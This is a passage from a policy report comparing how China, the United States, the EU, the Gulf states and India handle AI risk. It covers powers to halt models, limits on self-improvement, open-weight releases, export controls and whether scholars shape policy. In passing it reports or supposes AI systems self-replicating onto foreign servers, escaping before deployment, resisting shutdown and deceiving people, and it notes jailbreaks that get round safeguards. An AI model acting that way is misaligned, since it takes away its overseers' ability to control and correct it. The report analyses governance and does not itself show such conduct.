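The American guidance from October has a category for loss of control but China's emergency guidelines do not, so the two countries' domestic rules would not settle the matter either. If a Chinese company's agent copied itself onto an American server and then did nothing, American officials might call that a control incident. But the company might give it the lowest Chinese grade and never report it, in which case the Chinese government would have nothing to pass on through the channel.

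Three days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). This did not cancel the agreement, since an emergency channel does not require joint rules, but it showed that Trump thought he had agreed to little.

### Two accounts of the November meeting

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the source of these quotations, seems to draw on Japanese reporting, so his exact words may have differed slightly. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he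 rejected global regulation of AI in a speech in Shenzhen the same day.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific a day later, but he described the understanding in three ways. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

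"Any" is much broader than "major". A drone that chooses and hits one truck by itself has made a military decision, but few generals would call that a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 120 targets proposed by an AI system can approve the whole list in 40 minutes and will have been involved every time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

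The Chinese record contains neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted this proposal. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is on an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

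Xinhua's summary mentions online fraud and the return of illegal immigrants, so it would be odd for it to omit a limit on military AI if Chinese officials considered that limit a firm commitment. Still, short official summaries leave a lot out, and Chinese officials may prefer not to discuss weapons in public. The safest conclusion is that the leaders discussed human control and that the American side came away with a more definite idea of the result.

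A smaller sign of the same problem is that Xinhua was still calling the technology artificial intelligence two months after the White House announced in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence".

Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers far fewer decisions than Bessent's version, but both governments published it.

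### What survives negotiation

The proposals that scholars from rival states agree on are ones a country would want to carry out even if its rival did nothing. No government wants a software fault to launch its nuclear weapons, so it gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge of them. Research on testing is similar, because a laboratory that learns to catch a deceptive model benefits whether or not anyone else does the same. A channel for communicating about incidents needs both sides to respond, but it is cheap to run and neither side has to slow its AI development.

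Proposals that help only if the rival also complies tend to get lost between scholars' statements and government talks. The Shanghai signers wanted red lines that others could verify, which would mean letting foreigners check what happens inside a country's laboratories. The published accounts of the Trump–Xi talks include neither verifiable red lines nor limits on AI self-improvement, which scientists in the same series of dialogues had proposed in Beijing in 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to exchange views, but even the research and testing that scholars agree on have not become a joint government programme.

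Scholars who write together also usually leave out complaints about the other side, though they do this earlier in the process. Chinese analysts blame American export controls for much of the danger, and American officials warn about Chinese models. Omitting these complaints makes agreement possible but removes a cause of the problem from the discussion. The complaints return when governments meet. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said a day after it that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

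### Do consensus texts hide disagreement?

Zeng and Ravindran both sat on the panel for the 2025 Safety Report. In 2026 Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of human extinction from AI had been there all along, while Ravindran objected to opening a conversation with a risk of one in a million. The panel's list of names is therefore poor evidence that its members agreed about extinction.

The 2026 edition's writing team is just as mixed. It includes Tom Davidson, who has written at length about how an intelligence explosion might happen, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology that will change society over decades. They could work on the same text because it describes evidence and makes no recommendations. One of them would probably have left if they had needed to agree on whether to slow AI development.

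But the 2025 report says openly that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and its passage on loss of control describes the disagreement. The charge of hiding disagreement is fairer against people who quote the report as if 30 governments had endorsed every sentence, and partly fair against the 2026 summary, which left out the range of opinion.

The objection applies more strongly to the Singapore and Shanghai texts. Their signers accept a common wording and give no individual estimates, so a reader cannot tell which of them expect disaster and which merely cannot rule it out. The groups behind these texts and the Safety Report also overlap, so some of the agreement among the documents comes from the same people. Bengio chaired the Safety Report, helped to plan the Singapore conference and signed in Shanghai. Yao and Hinton advised on the report and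 also signed in Shanghai.

Signers could fix much of this by adding anonymous estimates to the common text. Experts in the 2025 Delphi study gave anonymous probabilities for 24 risks, so scientists are evidently willing to do it. A statement signed by 20 people would mean something quite different if their estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from one in a million to 90 per cent than if they ranged from 5 to 20 per cent.

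## Which safety measures does each view of the risk make politically possible?

A government's view of the risk makes some safety measures easier to defend than others, but it does not determine which ones it adopts. In June 2026, American officials forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline because of concerns about hacking. The Chinese government warns in official documents about AI that escapes human control, yet it has not passed the law that would let its cabinet suspend the training of such a system.

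Each view of the risk can reasonably be expected to favor different measures. Someone who thinks the danger comes from people misusing AI will want to test what models can do and limit who can use them. If the danger is AI that nobody can control, vetting customers does little good, and the state needs a way to stop the system in time. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is going without AI will want computing power, training and access to models, and will probably see a pause as another obstacle.

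Three contested measures show how accurate these expectations are: a government power to halt AI, limits on self-improving AI, and limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Zhou Hui's safety valve

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the clearest Chinese proposal for giving the government power to halt AI work. In a journal essay summarised by Concordia AI, he argues that the State Council, China's cabinet, should be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He calls this a legal "safety valve".

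Most of Zhou's essay is about ordinary problems in how China governs AI. He thinks the current patchwork of broad principles, rules for single sectors and low-ranking regulations leaves agencies poorly coordinated and unsure who is in charge. He wants one law to cover AI from design and training through to retirement. He also argues that regulating AI would give China more influence over global rules, which could persuade officials who have no interest in superintelligence.

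His case for the safety valve starts from leading scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Fines and lawsuits are no use after such a disaster, so the state has to be able to act beforehand. This is also a good reason for the valve to cover development as well as deployment. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let regulators suspend a public service that seriously violates them, but a model can escape before it has any public users, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

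Zhou insists on strict triggering criteria, so that officials cannot abuse the power. Concordia AI's summary mentions no specific thresholds, and good ones would be hard to write. Suppose 1 in 200 new models is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag four or five dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten suspensions would be mistakes. Companies would not tolerate permanent bans with that error rate, but they might tolerate a few weeks' delay while experts investigated. This is a strong argument for limiting the power to temporary suspensions.

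The proposal is unlikely to be adopted soon. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the national legislature later made vaguer plans and did not treat the law as urgent. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. He led one of the two groups of scholars who have written model laws, and his academy published its version as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). He presents the safety valve as a step to take after the main law, which has not yet passed. Interest in the subject continues, however, and Concordia AI was covering new expert drafts in October 2026.

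The Chinese state probably doesn't need a law to stop a company. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, held since June 2026 without any published regulation behind them, in which officials discussed restricting foreign access to the best models of Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). But if a law set clear triggers, companies would know what to test for and what would end a suspension. The law would also politically protect an official who had to stop a national champion on the word of a few scientists.

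Other Chinese experts have proposed something similar for international emergencies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that Zeng Yi co-led for the World Internet Conference, includes emergency protocols for halting deployment and suspending risky experiments, so they could apply to a model that is still in the laboratory. Its contributors include Zhang Linghan, who led the rival model law. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concludes that experts were driving this discussion, not yet the leadership.

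### Who can halt a model today?

The EU has the strongest standing power of the five regions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The EU established this power without persuading legislators that AI might escape human control. The AI Act's category of systemic risk also covers discrimination and disinformation, so members of parliament who cared only about elections could support the same power as those who feared extinction.

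However, this power applies only to the market. A company might have to withdraw a model from sale but could keep training it, because the Act exempts research. Zhou's version would cover both sale and training, at least as written.

The United States has no equivalent law, but it has shown that it can take a model offline within hours. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

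The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws. It also said other public models could find them, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

The order lasted 18 days. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials when it finds malicious use.

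This case shows that the use of halting powers need not depend on a fear of losing control of AI. Anthropic mentions no escape or refusal to shut down in its account of the order. Fear of misuse was enough to remove a product from what the company described as hundreds of millions of people. The president at the time called warnings of extinction a hoax three months later.

But the order would have been a poor tool against a runaway system. It restricted who could use the models, so American employees could have kept running and training them. It halted service only because Anthropic had no quick way to serve Americans alone. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A Chinese legal scholar and an American company want much the same safeguard.

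The White House has otherwise preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in early June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled. When the administration announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

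Some members of Congress want much more regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improves the chances of strict bills, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

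Neither India nor the Gulf states appear to have announced a power to halt AI development. India's voluntary guidelines recommend circuit breakers, and the government can block online services under its Information Technology Act, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could cut Indian users off from a foreign model, but it could not stop anyone in California from training one. A power to halt domestic development gives a country that buys its most advanced AI abroad little protection against loss of control. This may explain better than indifference why neither India nor the Gulf states seem to have announced one.

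The Gulf states have a different reason for not passing a statute. A minister in Abu Dhabi who wanted the state-backed company G42 to stop a training run could presumably just tell its managers. That would be quick, but outsiders would not know what might trigger such an instruction, or whether a trigger existed.

### Limits on self-improvement

A government could limit recursive self-improvement by banning it, by requiring a person to approve each upgrade, or by imposing a wait between generations. Anthropic, a private company, has tried the third method on itself. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

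The length of the wait between generations makes a big difference. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about 24 months. With a 14-day wait after each generation but the last, they take about 28 months, and with a 90-day wait, about 51. Even a short wait sets a minimum time per generation, so the process cannot produce endless generations by a fixed date. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to test the new model and has the authority to reject it.

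In China, Fang Binxing comes closest to endorsing a limit of this kind. One of his "four no's" would let AI improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. At their 2024 dialogue in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists also proposed restricting self-improvement. Zeng Yi would rather slow development until someone knows how to make a superintelligence benevolent.

Other prominent Chinese scholars have discussed the danger without clearly backing a limit. MIRI lists Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, along with Zeng, among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, and reports that all three worry about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", but someone with that fear might want better lie detection and no speed limit. Xue and Bowen Zhou, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in a July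 2026 forum in Shanghai that included discussion of self-improvement, but their participation doesn't show that they support restricting it.

EU institutions seem to have come closest to considering a limit. The scientific panel has discussed self-improvement, and the Commission's president wants slower development of the most advanced models. Neither is a limit, and the present Act's exemption for research would make one hard to enforce.

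In the United States, the strictest proposals come from politicians. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a private think tank, calls the danger from automated AI research significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. No researcher at a US government institution appears to have publicly proposed a ban like Khanna's.

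A ban on AI self-improvement would need a careful definition. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from using AI to write code and optimise chips, which laboratories have done for years, to models building their successors with no human involved, which Rhodium thinks is not yet possible but may be near. Banning the whole spectrum would outlaw work that most AI engineers already do, while a ban on only the far end might never apply, because a company could avoid it by keeping one person to approve the models' work.

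Critics of the American security framing say that treating AI as a race rules out any slowdown. Rhodium describes an argument to the contrary. Amodei and some advocates of tough policy towards China want tighter chip controls because they think AI self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage. But if self-improvement is also dangerous enough to need speed limits, the argument goes, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Strict chip controls would, on this argument, make a domestic speed limit possible by slowing China.

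The argument depends on the size of America's lead. Trump has said it is about a year, and four 90-day waits would use up nearly all of that if China did not also wait or slow down. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would give America 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of 6 times. If Trump instead let Chinese firms rent American computing power, the advantage would fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

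However, more computing power does not convert into a predictable number of months, and the plan would strain relations with China. Chinese officials would see it as holding China back so that America can take its time. They already blame export controls for the lack of trust between the two countries, and a joint limit on AI self-improvement would need either trust or very intrusive inspections.

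People who take self-improvement seriously do not necessarily support limits either. China's framework of September 2026 describes models that already improve themselves, yet it recommends monitoring and emergency response, and Chinese officials still call innovation the first priority. Jürgen Schmidhuber, at a Saudi state university, believes in self-improvement more firmly than most people who fear it, and he is helping a company pursue it.

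### Why China publishes its models

Chinese companies publish the weights of models that American companies would keep private and charge for. The central government approves of this, and the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which covers 2025 to 2035, stresses the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models enlarge the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

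Companies also have a practical reason to publish model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes a model's weights, foreign developers can run the model on their own hardware, and the company still gains attention from investors.

Chinese scholars have begun to weigh these benefits against the risks. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. Afterward, Tsinghua CISS asked how far open models are global public goods and what new security risks they bring as they become more able to act on their own.

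The evidence on misuse is fairly strong. Concordia AI reports that when the ministry think tank CAICT tested open-source coding models, 9.5 per cent of outputs in one set of tests could do real harm without any editing. The models also refused fewer than 40 per cent of more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. A company that hosts a model can detect an attacker and close the account, but not if the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

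Openness would also weaken Zhou's safety valve. The State Council could suspend further work on a dangerous open-weight model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded abroad. However, outside researchers can examine an open model for deceptive behaviour without its maker's permission, so publication may help people find control problems, even though it makes them harder to fix. The case for publication is stronger for a weak model, which researchers can study at little risk, than for one that can copy itself and evade shutdown, because releasing that model could be irreversible.

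Scholars who frame AI risk as misuse do not always recommend less access. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that people can strip the safety training out of a model and use it to help reconstruct dangerous biological materials. In an essay summarised by Concordia AI, she calls for stronger cooperation through the United Nations, rather than for developers to keep their most capable weights private. She also points out that developing countries struggle to get access to important biological databases, whose data protects people from disease.

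Legal scholars have suggested sorting models by risk. Gradient Flow describes an unofficial proposal from a scholars' roundtable, with options ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may adopt a similar system of "tiered governance". A tiered system would let officials keep promoting openness for most models, which makes it far easier to adopt than a general ban.

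### What the October export controls change

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed banning the export of 14 technologies and restricting the export of another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Twenty-three of the 40 technologies concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

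China's AI export controls would depend on how the technology reaches users abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. They would cover a company that deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology, but not people abroad who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

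The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the main change is that the government now has an official step at which it could refuse. A Straits Times columnist similarly wrote that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, but is not doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026).

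Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For open-weight models, the chokepoint has to come before publication. China's exemption for public technology is consistent with this loss of control, but it also means that a mistaken approval to publish would be permanent.

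The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. The exemption for online services fits that aim, since a company can monitor its online customers and cut them off, but it fits the aim of keeping Chinese know-how at home just as well. Before the draft appeared, a contributor to DigiChina's forum found it unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from worries about alignment or about technology leaking abroad. The hosts of the Trivium China Podcast think Beijing is balancing competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability.

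Loss of control does not seem to have been the main concern behind the rules, which apply only to exports. An agent that resists shutdown is as dangerous on a server in Hangzhou as on one in Frankfurt. A government worried chiefly about runaway AI would restrict what its companies may build or run at home.

The draft also breaks the link between a development framing and capacity-building. At the World AI Conference in July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of a Shanghai organisation meant to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Three months later, China proposed controls that could one day keep its best models from those countries. Most technology can still be exported freely, so the promise still has some value, but poorer countries now have reason to consider what they would do if Beijing withdrew it.

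### How the other regions argue about open models

The American argument is mainly about China. US officials accused Moonshot of illegally training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Moonshot denies the accusation, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes it as technically weak. Officials still suggested restricting access to Chinese models.

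These restrictions would be based on a complaint about theft. Someone who feared misuse would worry just as much about an equally capable American open model, because a terrorist can download either. Yet Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models. In *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also describes the debate as a contest between nations. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to restrict foreign open models while promoting domestic ones.

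The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model must assess whether people could lose control of it. The Commission can recall a model, but this works badly for open ones because a recall reaches only the developer and the sites that host the weights. Petropoulos and his colleagues think that governments, including those in Brussels and Beijing, have left the risks of open models largely unaddressed.

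In the Gulf, Eric Xing has opposed restrictions on open models, and the Abu Dhabi university he runs releases open models of its own. The UAE's AI minister fears that a few companies or countries could monopolise AI, which is also an argument for openness.

Indian developers can build on Chinese open models without paying an American company for each use, so they would lose a lot if China stopped releasing its best ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an independent Indian think tank, treats the question of when Chinese firms might reverse their strategy as geopolitical as well as technical. The benefits of open models give India's advisers a reason to oppose limits on access. But after the Hugging Face break-in, one of those advisers, Balaraman Ravindran, who had long put development first, co-wrote an article calling for tiered rules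 on access to models.

### The three measures by region

Several entries in this table give more than one answer because a scholar can support a measure that a government opposes. "Not discussed" means only that no official or state-affiliated scholar is known to have publicly proposed or rejected the measure.

| Region | Power to halt AI | Limits on self-improvement | Limits on open-weight models |
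|---|---|---|---|
| China | Proposed by Zhou Hui for development and deployment; the AI law has stalled | Proposed by Fang Binxing, as human approval of upgrades; not adopted | Partly adopted: registration of some transfers is in force, wider export controls were proposed in October 2026 |
| United States | No dedicated law; the government used export controls to similar effect in June 2026 | Proposed by members of Congress; at odds with the White House's opposition to slowing down | Officials have floated limits on Chinese models; Washington values open models of its own |
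| European Union | Adopted for models on the market; doubtful for research | Discussed by the scientific panel; not adopted | Partly adopted: open models with systemic risk must meet safety duties |
| Gulf states | Not discussed | Not discussed as a rule; Schmidhuber is working towards self-improving AI | Rejected by Eric Xing; no government limit announced |
| India | Voluntary circuit breakers adopted as guidance; no halting power proposed | Not discussed | Tiered access proposed by Ravindran and Joshi, though not specifically for open weights |

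## Do scholars change policy, or do they follow it?

Scholars have influenced AI policy most where officials had already decided to act and needed someone to supply language, tests or foreign contacts. There is much less evidence that they have persuaded a government to accept a restriction it did not want. In the two best-documented Chinese cases, an expert committee used a phrase about "human control" two years before Xi Jinping did, and a few prominent scholars built an association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

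### Four explanations

A scholar's warning can turn up later in an official text without the scholar having persuaded anybody. Officials may have picked a scholar who already agreed with them. The scholar and the officials may have reacted to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Or officials may have made the decision for another reason, such as diplomacy, and used the scholar's words to explain it.

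| Explanation | Timing | Authorship and wording | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Scholars speak first, and officials change their position afterwards | Officials adopt even the ideas that cost them something | New leaders who see the same evidence keep the policy |
| Selection | Officials hold the view before they appoint the scholars | Scholars write what their appointers already believed | New leaders bring in new advisers, and the advice changes |
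| Shared events | Both change soon after the same event | The wording may differ | The policy lasts as long as the danger does |
| Borrowed words | Officials take up the language when it helps with something else | Phrases match, but duties and budgets stay the same | New leaders keep the phrase only if it is still useful |

A change of government is the most useful test of whether scholars change policy or follow it, because it replaces the people in power overnight while the scientific evidence stays the same. Xi has led China since 2012, so the Chinese cases have to rely on timing, authorship and wording instead.

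### How "human control" reached Xi Jinping

In September 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry published six ethical norms for AI, one of which was to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee. Sheehan points out that this was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent what party leaders thought.

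Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and he was still using them when he visited Washington in September 2026. The committee wrote its sentence two years before the initiative, which is consistent with scholars having persuaded the government. Xue could also reach officials as an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In the same month as Xi's initiative, Xue and Andrew Yao co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction.

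The wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Party leaders had been saying for years that AI should be "controllable", and in 2019 a group led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had included the same idea in its principles. The committee may have expanded a party slogan, and the party may then have adopted the longer version.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that Xi's drafters worked from the committee's text, and that they would certainly have kept the phrase if they did. If they had a 30 per cent chance of writing much the same sentence without the text, the match raises the probability of borrowing to about 77 per cent. If the phrase were so unusual that that chance was only 1 per cent, the match would raise the probability to 99 per cent.

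Even proof that the drafters copied the sentence would not explain why they wanted it. Xi launched his initiative a few weeks before Britain's AI safety summit, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut them out of global rule-making. Promising human control required no concessions and showed that China had views on the subject.

The phrase has since gained some practical content. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Five months later, the standards committee TC260 issued its guidelines on AI emergencies.

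Zheng Nanning, who briefed that session, gave his first known public warning three months later. He may have been repeating what he had told the Politburo, or he may have spoken up because the leadership had just made the subject safe to discuss. The public record fits both explanations, as it does in most Chinese cases where a scholar speaks soon after a leader.

### The scholars who built an association

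The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is stronger evidence that scholars can persuade policymakers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

The association's leading figures were already well known to both Chinese officials and foreign scientists. Xi had publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter. The State Council listened to Xue's advice, and Zeng Yi had briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu, who now runs Tsinghua's security research centre, does not appear on the association's website, but she publicly announced the association and wrote a newspaper article about it.

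Some of these scholars were very worried. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

These scholars gained official standing in stages. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China attended, which gave Chinese scholars a model to cite. In June 2024 several of them told a Beijing conference that they would welcome a Chinese institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began presenting themselves as the natural candidates for China's institute. Some set up websites claiming to represent it.

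The winners launched CnAISDA in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. They combined several existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the ministry think tank CAICT, so the government did not have to choose between them. Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government supported it. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, as one possibility.

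As described in June 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members do, and it had no evident power over companies. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

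The scholars therefore had some effect, but they asked for something officials had their own reasons to grant. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If officials had come to believe Yao's warning about elimination, they would probably have responded with more than a telephone number at a university.

More optimistically, the association may be a first step. Singer and colleagues saw the Politburo session, held two months after the launch, as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. They also mention an industry alliance, guided by the industry ministry, that persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments similar to those international companies had made in Seoul. But Zheng, who briefed the Politburo, is not among the founders they name,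 and companies can sign voluntary commitments without giving up much.

Diplomats may also take over the role that the scholars created. In September 2025 the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle for AI safety. That organisation's members are governments, whereas CnAISDA is a network of research bodies.

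### When officials do not listen

*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the same newsletter, Geopolitechs, says that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but that many of these discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". The internet regulator had not hurried to issue new binding rules after its 2023 rules on generative AI. The newsletter's view of scholars' influence is an observer's impression and not a count, but it is supported by the fact that two groups of scholars wrote model AI laws and China still has no such law.

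Failed proposals matter because case studies tend to start from successful ones. If scholars make 50 proposals and officials adopt two, a researcher who traces those two to their origins will find a scholar behind both, even though officials ignored the other 48.

The events of 2023 are some evidence against the idea that scholars drive Chinese policy. In the first half of the year, after ChatGPT appeared, prominent Chinese scientists warned about AI more often and more urgently. In July, regulators published final rules on generative AI that were looser than their draft. Singer and colleagues link this loosening to the party's wish to revive the economy after its Covid lockdowns. However, the rules mostly restricted political content, so scientists who feared human extinction had no particular reason to want them stricter.

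Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China sees its technological and economic position. If they are right, the timing of a scholar's argument may matter more than its quality.

Scholars who warn about extreme risks also compete with much stronger institutions. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) contrasts them with the security agencies, which want control over information, and the economic ministries, which want AI in use quickly. A Chinese government initiative aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who have to meet these targets have a good reason to disregard a professor's paper. SCSP is an American think tank that studies technological competition with China, so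 it may pay more attention to ministries than to professors.

There is also a bias toward overstating scholars' influence. Much of the English-language evidence that Chinese scholars have influence comes from a small group of researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, who rely partly on interviews with people in that policy community. The interviewees know the subject best, but they also have some reason to think their own efforts mattered.

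### The "Cold War playbook"

Rivalry with the United States gives Chinese officials another reason to discount warnings that come from there. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that mainstream Chinese media covered these statements and that no official response followed.

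On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also proposed slowing down. But he said America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over China, and he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones.

This time the response was quick. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman was less blunt, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

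The contrast between the summer and September suggests that officials objected more to the attack on China than to the idea of slowing down. The comparison is imperfect because Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay and it attracted far more attention than the earlier statements, so a spokesman could not easily ignore foreign journalists' questions about it.

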